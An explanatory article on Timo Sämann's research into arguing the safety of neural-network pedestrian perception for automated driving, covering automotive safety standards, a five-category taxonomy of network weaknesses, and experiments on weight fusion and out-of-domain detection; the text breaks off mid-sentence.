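# Timo Sämann on arguing the safety of neural-network perception in automated driving

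## Sämann's work and the gaps in automotive safety standards

Timo Sämann is an engineer whose published work concerns the safety of deep neural networks (DNNs) in automated driving. A DNN is a many-layered model that learns its task from example data instead of following written rules. Automated vehicles use DNNs for perception, which means turning camera images or laser-scanner readings into a description of what is on the road, including where the pedestrians are. Planning software uses that description, so it may fail to account for a pedestrian the network missed.

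Showing that neural-network perception is safe enough for public roads is hard because engineers designed their methods of proof for software that people write line by line. Sämann, working with several groups of co-authors, proposes identifying the network's weaknesses, reducing them through specific steps during development and operation, and measuring the result.

### From image segmentation to safety

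Timo Sämann's earliest papers listed in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, are on perception engineering. The first, from 2018, was written with Karl Amende, Stefan Milz and three others and is about efficient semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel of an image. Two papers followed in 2019, one on more robust segmentation of video and one, with Martin Simon as first author, on detecting and tracking objects in three dimensions in real time.

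Safety became the main subject of Sämann's work in 2020. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) set out a framework for describing a network's weaknesses and choosing measures against them ("HAD" stands for highly automated driving). Sämann was then at the Kronach site of Valeo, a car-parts supplier, and his two co-authors were at Volkswagen. The three cautioned that the paper was not a complete strategy that industry could apply. In the same year, Sämann was one of seven authors of a workshop paper, led by Gesina Schwalbe, on how to structure the safety argument for a perception network. In 2021 he co-wrote a survey of practical AI safety methods with 40 others.

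The last two papers that dblp lists return to technical methods. One, from 2022, combines the weights of trained networks to improve their accuracy and calibration, meaning how well a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The other, from 2023, is about recognising at runtime that the input differs from the training data. TU Ilmenau's bibliography also lists Sämann's 2024 dissertation, *Mechanisms to increase the safety of safety-critical Deep Neural Network-based environmental perception*. Horst-Michael Groß of that university co-authored four of the earlier papers. Sämann is the sole author of only the dissertation, so a view in any of the papers belongs to all of that paper's authors.

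Much of this work coincided with KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance"), a German research project funded by the federal economics ministry that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. According to Nagel (2022) in *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, the final report on Valeo's share of the project, the partners wanted methods for assuring AI-based driving functions and a worked-out assurance argument for one such function. They also hoped to bring industry closer to an agreed test strategy by talking to standards committees and certifiers. Nagel describes the goal as turning a "black box" into an ever lighter "grey box", a module whose behaviour engineers can observe, assess and influence. The partners aimed to estimate the remaining risk better and did not expect to eliminate it.

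The partners chose pedestrian detection as their example, according to *KI Absicherung*, the project page of fortiss, one of the research institutes involved. Valeo worked on drawing three-dimensional boxes around pedestrians, first using a single camera and then a camera and a laser scanner together. Nagel also reports on weight fusion and out-of-domain detection, the subjects of Sämann's 2022 and 2023 papers, which suggests that those papers came from the project.

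### A pedestrian detector and its safety case

A typical pedestrian detector takes an image and returns a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score. Developers train it on many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output comes close to the marks. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network may have hundreds of millions of weights.

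A neural network that detects people can miss someone, which risks a collision, or report a person who is not there, which may cause hard braking and a rear-end collision. Sämann and colleagues call both of these errors, meaning measurable malfunctions of the network, and use "failure" only for a malfunction of the whole driving system. Not every error leads to a failure. If the network misses someone in one video frame and finds them in the next, the car may still brake in time.

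A safety case, which Sämann's papers call an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For a pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that perception errors will not cause the car to hit people at city junctions in daylight. Engineers would divide that into smaller claims, for instance that the training images cover the kinds of people and lighting found at such junctions, and that the network misses no more than a stated share of pedestrians within braking distance. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and Sämann and colleagues accept two kinds, statistical results and well-documented design processes.

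A safety argument depends heavily on its stated context, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and light, in which an automated driving system is meant to work. Good test results from dry streets at noon are not evidence that the system performs well in snow at night.

### Why a learned function fits ISO 26262 badly

Carmakers already had a demanding safety standard when DNNs arrived. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. According to Borg and colleagues, engineers list the hazards of a function and rate each one by how likely people are to be exposed to it, how well the driver could control the situation and how severe the harm could be. The combined rating gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest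 development rules at D. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Developers then derive software requirements and trace them to individual pieces of code. They inspect that code and measure how much of its structure their tests have exercised.

The last steps reveal little about a pedestrian detector. An inspector can read the program that runs the network, but it is a generic routine for multiplying and adding numbers, and everything the detector has learned about pedestrians is in the weights. A test with one image may execute nearly every line of the program, so a high coverage score is almost no evidence that the detector will work on the next image.

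Requirements are also a problem. An engineer can write a complete rule for when a car door should lock, but no one can write one for what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, given children half hidden by parked cars, people in wheelchairs and people carrying umbrellas. In practice, the training images take the place of the missing specification. Aviation has the same difficulty. In a report for NASA that Borg and colleagues review, Bhattacharyya and colleagues judged that the hardest obstacle to certifying adaptive systems is that safety standards require a complete description of behaviour.

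One of the three ratings used to determine an ASIL is how well a driver could control the situation, but an automated car may have no one ready to do so. Heckemann and colleagues, also in the review, considered this one of the two main difficulties of developing autonomous vehicles under ISO 26262.

Borg and colleagues held six workshops with partners from the Swedish automotive industry to learn how practitioners viewed the mismatch. The workshops were part of a project that included Volvo AB and Volvo Cars, and they used a camera-based detector of animals on the road as their example. Participants wanted the detector to avoid both missed animals and false alarms in dusk, rain or sun glare, and they called this robustness. When asked, in effect, what robustness meant, they tended to fall back on "something you can trust", which no test can check. Borg and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262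 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs". The workshops are modest evidence for such a broad claim, because they drew on one country's industry and, as Borg and colleagues concede, this part of the research was ad hoc and hard to replicate. The standard's clauses on code inspection and structural coverage are stronger evidence, since anyone can check them against how a neural network works.

A "safety cage", proposed by Heckemann and colleagues, would let developers keep ISO 26262 without applying its strictest requirements to the network. The cage is a simple, independent monitor that watches the sensor input and triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop, when the car is about to enter a dangerous state. Developers would build the monitor to a high integrity level and the complex function it guards to ordinary quality standards. Borg and colleagues recommend the idea, but it is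 of limited use for perception. A simple monitor can detect that the car is too close to an obstacle picked up by a distance sensor. To detect that the network has misclassified a pedestrian as a signpost, however, it would need its own perception system, and developers would then have to argue that this second system is safe.

### Hazards without a fault

A perception system could comply fully with ISO 26262 and still be unsafe. ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448 that the older standard assumes the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. But a pedestrian detector with no hardware fault or programming mistake can still be inadequate for a particular scene. It may, for example, overlook a person because nobody like that person appeared in its training data.

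This second field is called safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, whether the specification has a gap or the technology performs too poorly. An insufficiency can lie dormant until a particular condition triggers it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance caused it to misread the sign. Sämann and colleagues reason about neural networks in much the same way. They use "DNN insufficiency" to mean a systematic, latent weakness that produces an error when particular data trigger it.

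When they wrote, the available SOTIF document was ISO/PAS 21448 of January 2019. They call it a draft, though ISO had published it as a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard. They objected that it covered machine learning only up to level 2 on the SAE scale of driving automation, where the driver must monitor the system and remains the fallback. Beyond that, they found its treatment very general and said it would "lack technical depth and practical use". They concluded that new standards work, or an extension of the existing documents, would be beneficial. They did not analyse ISO 26262 itself, and remarked only that large parts of the traditional safety processes are not fully applicable or sufficient for DNNs.

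The restriction to level 2 matters because at that level the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human still watches the road and may notice a pedestrian the system overlooks. From level 3 on, the system monitors the road itself, and at level 4 it must also bring the car to safety when something goes wrong. Highly automated driving, the subject of the 2020 paper, begins roughly where the 2019 document's coverage ends.

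Sämann and colleagues' complaint was mostly fair on scope. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was intended for automation levels 1 and 2. It added that users could consider it for higher levels, but cautioned that additional measures might be necessary. The limit applied to the whole document, however, and not just to machine learning. The table of contents supports the complaint about depth. The document had 54 pages, and the only part whose title refers to training, an annex on off-line training, started on page 52, with the bibliography on page 54.

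### What the later standards settle

ISO replaced the 2019 document in June 2022 with a full standard, ISO 21448:2022. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the standard applies to automation levels 1 to 5, so the complaint about levels no longer applies. It also has a new clause on what manufacturers must monitor after customers start using the function.

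ISO 21448 covers functions that use machine learning, even if it has no rules specific to DNNs. Its introduction singles out such functions, and ISO places "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" within the standard's scope. A pedestrian detector that performs too poorly therefore falls under ISO 21448. This is compatible with the statement by Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions DNNs.

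ISO later published a document devoted to AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024). (Pavlitska and colleagues incorrectly date it to 2022; it was still awaiting publication in October 2024.) Its subject is close to what Sämann and colleagues had asked for. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by the output of AI components, concentrates on machine learning, and describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to build a safety claim. Like ISO 21448, it is now marked "to be revised". The American standard UL 4600 also addresses machine learning.

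Standards have since done less to address the complaint about technical depth than the one about scope. ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800 does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. This is defensible, since methods change faster than committees can revise standards, but a team with a pedestrian detector still has to work out for itself which of the network's weaknesses to address in its safety argument. When Pavlitska and colleagues did this in 2026, they found the list of properties in ISO/PAS 8800 too broad for vehicle perception and used the five insufficiencies from Sämann's 2020 paper instead.

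## From network weaknesses to a safety claim

The strategy Sämann and colleagues set out in 2020 is based on a causal account of how perception fails. Engineers who know how a development choice can lead to a dangerous manoeuvre can decide where to intervene and explain to an assessor what each intervention is for.

### How a missed pedestrian comes about

Sämann and colleagues trace a network's weaknesses to two kinds of cause, which they compare to nature and nurture. "Inherited reasons" lie in the principles of current AI technology. Sämann and colleagues doubt, for instance, that these principles can reproduce common sense. They expected little short-term progress on this, so they accept the inherited reasons as given. Their strategy addresses the "acquired reasons", which arise during development from how engineers specify the ODD and the data, which network architecture they choose,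 how they train the network and what they do to it afterwards.

Suppose a team trains a pedestrian detector on images in which hardly anyone wears a long rain cape. The detector may then have an insufficiency that stays hidden through months of testing in dry weather. The inherited reason for it is that the network learns patterns from its images and has no general knowledge that people cover themselves in the rain. The acquired reason is that the team didn't request such images when specifying the data. If a person in a cape steps off the kerb and the detector misses them, the camera image is the triggering data and the missing box around the person is the error.

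Whether the error becomes a failure depends on the situation. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second. If the detector processes ten images a second and misses the person in one of them, the car travels about 1.4 metres before the next image. If it misses the person for two seconds, the car travels about 28 metres, which is more than it would normally need to brake to a halt on a wet road. The same two-second miss does no harm if the person is still waiting on the pavement, or if a laser scanner detects them and the car brakes.

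Engineers can therefore add images of people in rain clothing, which removes an acquired reason for the network's weakness, or add the laser scanner, which leaves the network as weak as before but stops its error from spreading. Sämann and colleagues classify the first measure as a mechanism on the network itself and the second as a mechanism at system level.

### Five insufficiencies

The strategy sorts insufficiencies into five categories by where they appear. Lack of generalization occurs when the input data follow a different distribution from the training data. The rain cape is one example. Another is a network trained on European-looking cities that loses accuracy in Asia. Even a new mounting angle for the camera can have this effect.

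Lack of robustness is a drop in performance caused by disturbances in the input, such as dust, raindrops or squashed insects on the lens. It also covers adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes that people hardly notice but that can completely alter the network's output. An attacker can apply them as stickers on an object or on the camera. Robustness and generalization are hard to separate in practice, since a rainy evening changes the scene and also leaves drops on the lens.

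Lack of explainability means that nobody can say rigorously which features of an image led to the network's decision. This can keep engineers from finding out why the detector will miss a person, though it does not cause the miss itself. If they could see that the network relies only on people's legs, for example, they would expect it to miss someone standing behind a parked car.

Lack of plausibility shows in the network's output, which may include a pedestrian of impossible size or in a physically impossible place. Sämann and colleagues also count misleading confidence scores as a lack of plausibility, because modern networks tend to be overconfident and sometimes assign high confidence to false predictions.

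The fifth category, lack of efficiency, covers computing time, the number of operations and parameters, and memory. It affects safety in two ways. First, a correct detection can come too late. If a network needs 300 milliseconds per image, a car at 50 km/h moves about four metres before the network produces its result. Second, an automated car has limited hardware for many functions, so a network that uses too much of it may leave no room for a second network as a backup.

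### Measuring the weaknesses

To show that a mechanism has reduced a weakness, engineers have to measure it. Sämann and colleagues distinguish four families of metrics.

Prediction quality metrics compare the network's output with the correct answer. A common one is intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box scores 1, and a box of the right size shifted left by half its width scores one third. Engineers can test robustness and generalization with the same metrics by altering the test images, for example with added noise.

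Efficiency metrics record running time, operations, parameters and storage, either for the network alone or together with the mechanisms that guard it.

The strategy uses the term "safety metrics" narrowly, for metrics that draw on the network's internal structure, for example through heat maps of the image areas that influenced a decision or maps of the network's uncertainty. Sämann and colleagues wrote that such metrics were hardly researched, and not to the extent or quality that carmakers require. The share of pedestrians missed within braking distance may be the number an assessor would most like to see, but the strategy counts it as prediction quality because calculating it requires only the network's outputs and the correct answers.

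Data metrics describe how accurate and consistent the labels are, how realistic the synthetic images look, and how completely and densely the data cover the input space that the ODD defines. The three authors knew of no solid approach for coverage. Ten attributes such as weather, age and clothing, with five values each, give almost ten million combinations, and the engineers may have picked the wrong attributes.

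The measurements let engineers compare mechanisms and choose the most effective ones, and they provide statistical evidence for the assumptions in the safety case. To support a claim that the training images cover the people and lighting at city junctions, engineers need the kind of metric that was missing in 2020.

### From weaknesses to requirements

In *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (2020), Schwalbe, Knie, Sämann and colleagues then derived safety requirements from the weaknesses. The core of the paper was Schwalbe's rather than Sämann's. In the doctoral thesis *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), which reprints the paper, Schwalbe reports having contributed more than half of the content, with a focus on the insufficiencies and the argument structure. The paper also builds on an earlier structure from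 Schwalbe and Schels's *Strategies for Safety Goal Decomposition for Neural Networks* (2019), which covered representative test cases, robustness, inner logic and the detection of failures.

The workshop paper has four insufficiencies. One is the black-box property, which harms the safety case indirectly because it hinders inspection and the choice of test cases. The other three can cause hazardous failures directly:

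- A lack of simple generalization, as when a detector does badly in rain because few training images showed rain.
- Incorrect internal logic. A network may have learned to expect pedestrians below traffic lights instead of recognising them by their bodies.
- Instability, where a slight change to the image, possibly an invisible one, drastically changes the output.

Schwalbe and colleagues turn each of these three into a goal and break it down in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that divides a safety claim into sub-claims and links them to evidence. For generalization, the network must perform well enough overall and on every safety-critical subset, such as partly hidden people or people of a certain age. For logic, it must represent the relevant concepts internally and reason correctly with them, which engineers may check formally or by inspection. For stability, its behaviour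 must not change under small, realistic disturbances. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that identifying all the relevant disturbances remains a challenge.

The goals depend on one another. Testers can try only a finite number of images, so they assume that the detector will treat similar images similarly. If it finds a child next to a red car, they expect it to find the same child next to a blue one. This assumption holds only if the network uses sensible features and does not react to trivial changes. A good test score therefore means little without separate evidence of both.

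Schwalbe and colleagues argue that verification and validation alone cannot give enough confidence, because nobody can fully specify the scenes on a public road or tell how far from a tested image the result still holds. Good development practice is not enough either, since the industry has too little field experience with DNNs in automated driving. They therefore want diverse evidence from design, data collection and training, from mechanisms that check the running system, and from testing and formal methods.

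This is a convincing argument against relying on tests alone, but it is weaker as a positive case for safety. The authors leave it to future work to determine how much each method reduces the overall risk, and several kinds of evidence can share one flaw. If a data specification omits rain capes, the omission will affect the training images, the test images, and probably any monitor that learns from them.

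Sämann co-wrote both 2020 lists, yet they do not match:

| Strategy paper | Workshop paper |
|---|---|
| Generalization | Simple generalization |
| Robustness | Stability |
| Explainability | Black-box property |
| Plausibility | No category of its own; plausibility checks appear as a runtime mechanism |
| Efficiency | Left out explicitly |
| No category of its own | Internal logic |

The workshop paper's scope explains part of the difference. It covers missed and false detections but not late ones, so efficiency is less relevant. Plausibility and internal logic also overlap, since a network with faulty logic may well produce implausible output, but they need different checks. An engineer can spot a floating pedestrian from the output, whereas a detector that looks for pedestrians below traffic lights may give plausible output until someone crosses elsewhere.

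A later list from the KI Absicherung project, in Schwalbe's (2023) slides *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, is longer again, with twelve "safety concerns". That term comes from related work at Bosch and also appears in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023). The list includes plausibility and efficiency once more, and half of its entries concern data, including poor labels and an inadequate description of the ODD. In the strategy paper's terms, most of these data concerns would be acquired reasons rather than insufficiencies.

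### How the project argued robustness

The KI Absicherung partners continued to develop the argument until 2022. Nagel describes Valeo's contribution, which was a team effort and may not reflect Sämann's personal view.

The project's argument starts with the car and works down to the network. One unsafe action is failing to brake when a pedestrian is inside the zone that is critical at the car's current speed. Engineers describe how this could happen in "loss scenarios", which combine a weakness of the network with a triggering event and the possible consequences. From each scenario they derive a requirement for the network. A network that meets the requirement avoids the scenario, and the weakness behind it is under control. The strategy paper had only sketched this connection between the hazard analysis familiar to safety engineers and the weaknesses familiar to AI developers.

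Robustness was one of the topics Valeo developed furthest. Its team drew a reusable GSN pattern in which engineers compare a network's performance on clean images with its performance on the same images after adding an artificial disturbance. The team filled in the pattern for changes in sun and brightness, random noise and local motion blur, then compared a basic network with one that had received extra training on altered images. In a second diagram, on development, engineers had to argue that each mechanism increased overall robustness and that its negative side effects were negligible.

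Valeo used Dempster-Shafer theory to assess how sure anyone should be that the top goal holds, which test results do not settle. The theory represents belief as an interval instead of a single probability, and the width of the interval shows how much is unknown. Nagel describes three steps. First, experts judge each sub-goal, and the team converts their judgements into numbers called masses. Second, the team combines these into masses for the top goal. Third, it translates the result into a verdict on whether to accept or reject the goal, and with what certainty.

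In an invented example, experts assign a mass of 0.7 to "the network is robust to noise", 0.1 to "it is not" and 0.2 to "we cannot tell". Belief in the goal then lies between 0.7 and 0.9. For motion blur they assign 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 0.95. If the top goal requires both and the judgements are independent, multiplying the lower and upper ends gives an interval from 0.56 to about 0.86. This interval is wider than either of the first two, as it should be when a claim depends on two uncertain things.

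Valeo first tried the method on a simplified argument with two disturbances and two data sets for each, and later applied it to experimental results for two networks, with two disturbances at three strengths. The method shows doubt that a pass mark alone would hide. But the masses start as expert opinion, and correct arithmetic can't make them better founded.

The team left one of its GSN diagrams out of the overall argument because it relied on an analysis method called Meta LRP, for which no experimental evidence was available.

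### Is the list complete, and how much is enough?

Sämann and colleagues claim that their five categories give "comprehensive coverage" of DNN insufficiencies. This is in tension with their warning that industry should not treat the paper as a complete strategy, but the two statements are compatible if the claim concerns only the categories. Any weakness has to appear somewhere, and the input, inner workings, output and hardware do seem to be the only places to look.

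If engineers argue in a safety case that a detector is safe because they have dealt with each of its weaknesses, they assume that they haven't missed an important one. Broad categories cannot guarantee this, because a team can have an entry for generalization and still never think of rain capes. The two 2020 lists also differ, which gives little reason to think that anyone had found the definitive one. The lists are still useful, since an argument that leaves out a known weakness is plainly deficient, but they support only the more modest claim that engineers have addressed the weaknesses they know of.

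The second gap is the lack of thresholds. Suppose a new training method halves the share of pedestrians a detector misses in fog, from 8 to 4 per cent. This reduces the insufficiency, but the five categories and four metric families don't establish whether the detector is safe enough for a foggy road. Schwalbe and colleagues require "sufficient" performance without giving a figure. The figure has to come from outside the list, by deciding how much risk is acceptable and calculating what share of pedestrians the detector can miss within that limit. The KI Absicherung partners recognised part of the problem and, according to Nagel, worked to give the requirements numerical values. They also faced the related question of how to balance a network's overall performance against rare cases, which was still open at the end of 2020.

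Sämann and colleagues openly equate reducing insufficiencies with increasing safety, and write that their mechanisms "automatically" lead to fewer errors. Both claims are hasty. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that pruning, which shrinks a network to make it more efficient, typically reduces accuracy or robustness. A team could therefore improve one of the five properties and end up with a more dangerous detector. Valeo later demanded an argument about side effects, which is a sensible correction.

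The strategy also leaves the specific links between mechanisms and insufficiencies to future work. This is a serious omission for a safety case, because an assessor will ask why each measure should reduce a given weakness. The paper gives brief reasons for many mechanisms, such as adversarial training for robustness, but no systematic mapping.

### The five categories in a risk analysis

Pavlitska and colleagues assessed how much risk each of the five categories carries, which the strategy paper had not attempted. They studied a camera-based perception system in a car at automation level 3 or higher, combining the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with the threat analysis from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, in which analysts rate an attack's impact and feasibility.

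Their security ratings for nine threat scenarios were as follows:

| Insufficiency | Threat scenario | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Unseen object makes the network fail | Medium | High |
| Generalization | Shift in the data leads to a missed detection | Medium | High |
| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception | Medium | Medium |
| Efficiency | Delayed output affects planning | Low | Low |
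| Explainability | Misclassification goes unnoticed because nobody can trace it | Medium | Medium |
| Plausibility | Inconsistent object causes a wrong control decision | Low | Medium |
| Robustness | Crafted object adds noise to the sensor data | Medium | High |
| Robustness | Manipulated images poison the training data | High | High |
| Robustness | Sticker on a vehicle makes it look like empty road | Medium | High |

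The most pressing weaknesses in the analysis are lack of generalization and lack of robustness. The analysis also shows why it helps to consider safety and security together. An attacker can exploit the same sensitivity that makes a detector err when its lens is dirty. Pavlitska and colleagues found that lack of plausibility has a relatively low safety impact but poses a higher security risk.

The ratings are only a first ordering. Pavlitska and colleagues call them inherently subjective, since they relied on their own judgement and had neither incident data nor a wider panel of experts. They also based some of the safety ratings on different assumptions. They gave implausible output the middle controllability class, C2, because a driver may regain control, but gave robustness the worst class, C3, because a level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. If they had assumed no driver in both cases,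 implausible output might look considerably more harmful.

Pavlitska and colleagues also use the categories differently from the 2020 strategy, where plausibility is a property of the network's output. Among other threats to plausibility, they list an attacker who places unrealistically shaped objects in front of the car. This is a problem with the input and could equally count as a lack of generalization. Two teams using the same five category names could therefore classify the same hazard differently, and an assessor comparing their safety cases would have to check the definitions first.

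## Evidence from training and runtime monitoring

Sorting a network's weaknesses into categories does not reduce any of them. For that, the 2020 strategy lists safety mechanisms for every stage of a network's life:

| Stage | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Network design | Automatic architecture search; networks that use the order of video frames; ensembles of several networks; fusion of camera and laser scanner |
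| Training data | Adversarial examples; cropped, flipped, rotated or noisy copies of images |
| Training | Loss functions that reflect safety; a weaker "student" network that learns from a better "teacher" |
| After training | Calibration of the confidence scores |
| Testing and verification | Heat maps; formal proofs; a deliberate search for inputs that cause errors |
| Operation | Uncertainty estimates; out-of-distribution detection |
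| Maintenance | Adapting the network to new sensors |

Sämann and two colleagues acknowledged gaps in the catalogue. Formal proofs did not scale to state-of-the-art networks. They had no recommendation for teaching a network a new kind of object without harming its recognition of the old ones, and they left open how cars should detect and report failures on the road. They also warned that the training choices with the best benchmark scores are not necessarily the safest. Giving extra weight to pedestrians along the car's path might be safer.

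Most of these mechanisms address one kind of weakness, so a safety case will usually need several. Sämann later tested two of them with different co-authors. Weight fusion, which is related to the ensemble but takes less computation, changes the network before it goes into the car. Out-of-domain detection monitors the network's input during driving.

### Fusing the weights of two networks

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can have different weak spots if their weights start from different random values. An ensemble uses this by running several networks on each image and averaging their predictions. But running four networks takes four times as long as running one. At 50 milliseconds per network, a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.8 metres before four networks produced a result, compared with 0.7 metres for one. According to Nagel, even a doubled runtime often rules a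 method out for products.

Sämann, Hammam and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation*, averaged the weights instead of the predictions, so that the car has to run only one network. Each fused weight is a mixture of the two weights at the same position:

fused weights = α × first set + (1 − α) × second set

If a weight is 0.20 in the first network and 0.40 in the second, an α of 0.1 gives 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.38.

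Averaging can easily ruin a network, and Sämann and colleagues proposed three conditions for it to help:

- **The two sets of weights must be similar.** Engineers string all the weights of each network into one long vector and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A value of 1 means that they are parallel and 0 that they are at right angles. Similarity matters because two networks can make nearly the same predictions with their internal filters in a different order. Averaging would then mix filters that have nothing to do with each other.
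- **The two networks should make different mistakes.** Sämann and colleagues measure this with a method they call oracle testing. They use the correct labels to count a pixel as right if at least one network got it right, and then calculate the mIoU of the combined result.
- **Both networks should have a low validation loss**, which is their error on images kept out of training.

Suppose two networks each label 90 of 100 pixels correctly. If they are wrong about the same ten pixels, the oracle also labels 90 correctly. If their mistakes do not overlap, it labels all 100 correctly, and fusion can improve accuracy more.

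The conditions on similarity and mistakes conflict, because networks with similar weights tend to make similar mistakes. In one experiment, Sämann and colleagues continued training a finished network at ten different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and fused each result with the original. A middle rate worked best. At the three highest rates, the cosine similarity fell below about 0.925, and no value of α produced a better network than the original.

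They chose α by trying values in steps of 0.05 and keeping the one with the highest mIoU, usually on the validation images. Finer steps raised the mIoU by at most 0.1 points. The best mixtures were often about 90 per cent one network and 10 per cent the other. Equal shares sharply reduced the mIoU in Valeo's experiments with independently trained networks.

### Better averages and lower recall

The main experiments used DeepLabV3+, an established segmentation network, and BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. Sämann and colleagues took 5,000 images for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. In about one in five images they found mislabeled objects, which they excluded from training and evaluation. They trained the network four times from different random starts and fused every pair, which gave six fused networks.

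With α at 0.1, the six networks averaged 62.24 per cent mIoU, 1.10 points more than the networks they came from. Precision rose by 2.92 points to 75.28 per cent, but recall fell by 1.34 points to 72.69 per cent. One lucky training run is less likely to explain these changes across six networks, though the six came from only four earlier ones.

Precision is the share of pixels assigned to a class that actually belong to it. Recall is the share of pixels in a class that the network finds. For pedestrians, low precision means the network detects people who aren't there, while low recall means it misses all or part of a person, so the car may not brake for them.

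The recall figure is an average over all classes, so it does not prove that the fused networks missed more pedestrians. There is some reason to suspect that they did, because Sämann and colleagues observed fewer small objects in the output, including people and traffic lights, as α approached 0.5. The effect on recall also depends on the architecture. Recall fell for DeepLabV3+ on a second data set, Cityscapes, but rose by 0.22 to 1.56 points for the two other architectures they tested.

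A higher intersection over union for pedestrians would not show that the network misses fewer pedestrian pixels. For example, if an image has 1,000 pedestrian pixels and a network finds 800 of them but wrongly marks 400 others as pedestrian, its intersection over union is 800 divided by 1,400, or 57 per cent. If fusion reduces the correct pixels to 780 and the false ones to 250, the score rises to 62 per cent, although the network now misses 220 pedestrian pixels instead of 200. Choosing α by mIoU can therefore favour a value that makes the network miss more pedestrian pixels.

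The expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.031 to 0.034. To calculate it, engineers group the network's predictions by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, and average the gaps. If the network is 90 per cent confident in a group and right 80 per cent of the time, the gap for that group is 0.10.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The figures above imply an average ECE of 0.065 for the four original networks. The paper's later comparison with ensembles gives an ECE of 0.194 for what appear to be the same four networks, with the same average mIoU on BDD100K. Sämann and colleagues do not explain the difference. Fusion lowers the error in both comparisons, so an assessor could accept that it helps, but should ask for the calculation before relying on a number. Nagel adds that a safety argument must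 establish how the rest of the car uses the confidence scores and whether that use is safe.

### Fog, night, rain and snow

Sämann and colleagues also tested networks trained on BDD100K with ACDC, a collection of road scenes in bad conditions, using 400 images for each condition. They made two kinds of comparison. In one, they trained a finished network for ten more rounds and fused the original with one of the ten later versions. In the other, they used the four independently trained networks and compared fusion with an ensemble. The scores are mIoU in per cent:

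| Test images | Original network | Original fused with later version | Average of four networks | Fusion of the four | Ensemble of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 60.81 | 62.05 | 61.14 | 62.32 | 62.88 |
| Fog | 44.34 | 47.38 | 45.48 | 46.80 | 47.35 |
| Night | 22.08 | 24.95 | 23.32 | 24.14 | 24.78 |
| Rain | 42.08 | 44.60 | 41.99 | 41.86 | 43.40 |
| Snow | 37.28 | 41.56 | 38.45 | 38.76 | 39.61 |

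The paper's most impressive result is the gain of 4.28 points in snow. An older method that averages the original and all ten later versions equally scored 36.94 in snow, slightly worse than the original. This suggests that the choice of version and of α mattered.

However, the large gains come from a single fused network. When Sämann and colleagues fused the four independently trained networks, the score in snow rose by only 0.31 points and the score in rain fell slightly. Nagel warns in Valeo's final report that benchmarks usually give one score per method, so the apparent benefit of a safety mechanism may be a statistical outlier. Retraining a network many times takes a lot of computation, so Valeo tried short bursts of extra training instead. These networks varied less than networks trained from scratch, so the method could serve only as a first approximation.

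Even if the gains hold up, they start from a poor baseline. At night the fused network scores 24.95, well under half its score on BDD100K. The gains would support a claim that fusion improved generalization, but not that the network is ready to drive at night.

The ensemble beat fusion in all five rows, by 0.55 to 1.54 points, but took four times as long to run. Fusion had the lower calibration error on BDD100K, at 0.114 against 0.159. Fusion is a good choice for a car with limited hardware, but it lacks an ensemble's redundancy. Sämann and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that several networks can check one another, and that one can take over if another malfunctions.

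In a safety case, the experiments support the claim that fusion can make a segmentation network more accurate on average without slowing it down, but not that a car with a fused network will miss fewer pedestrians. To get evidence of that, engineers could choose α based on the share of pedestrians found within braking distance and then test the result on new images. They would also have to repeat the work for networks that draw boxes around people, since Sämann and colleagues left object detection to future research.

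### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Even a better network is unreliable in conditions its training data did not cover. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) presented a proof of concept for a monitor that recognises such conditions while the car is driving. After an alarm, the car could rely on another network with different training data or sensors, or enter an emergency mode that ends automated driving as soon as possible.

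DeepLabV3+ has an encoder, which condenses the image into a smaller set of features, and a decoder, which turns these features into a class for every pixel. Sämann and Gross trained the network as usual and then froze all its weights. They added an extra layer followed by a second decoder, which is trained to rebuild the original image from the encoder's features. The features contain a third as many numbers as the image, so the decoder cannot simply copy it. They assume that the decoder learns to rebuild images like those in the training data and does worse on unfamiliar ones.

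The score for the rebuilt image is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

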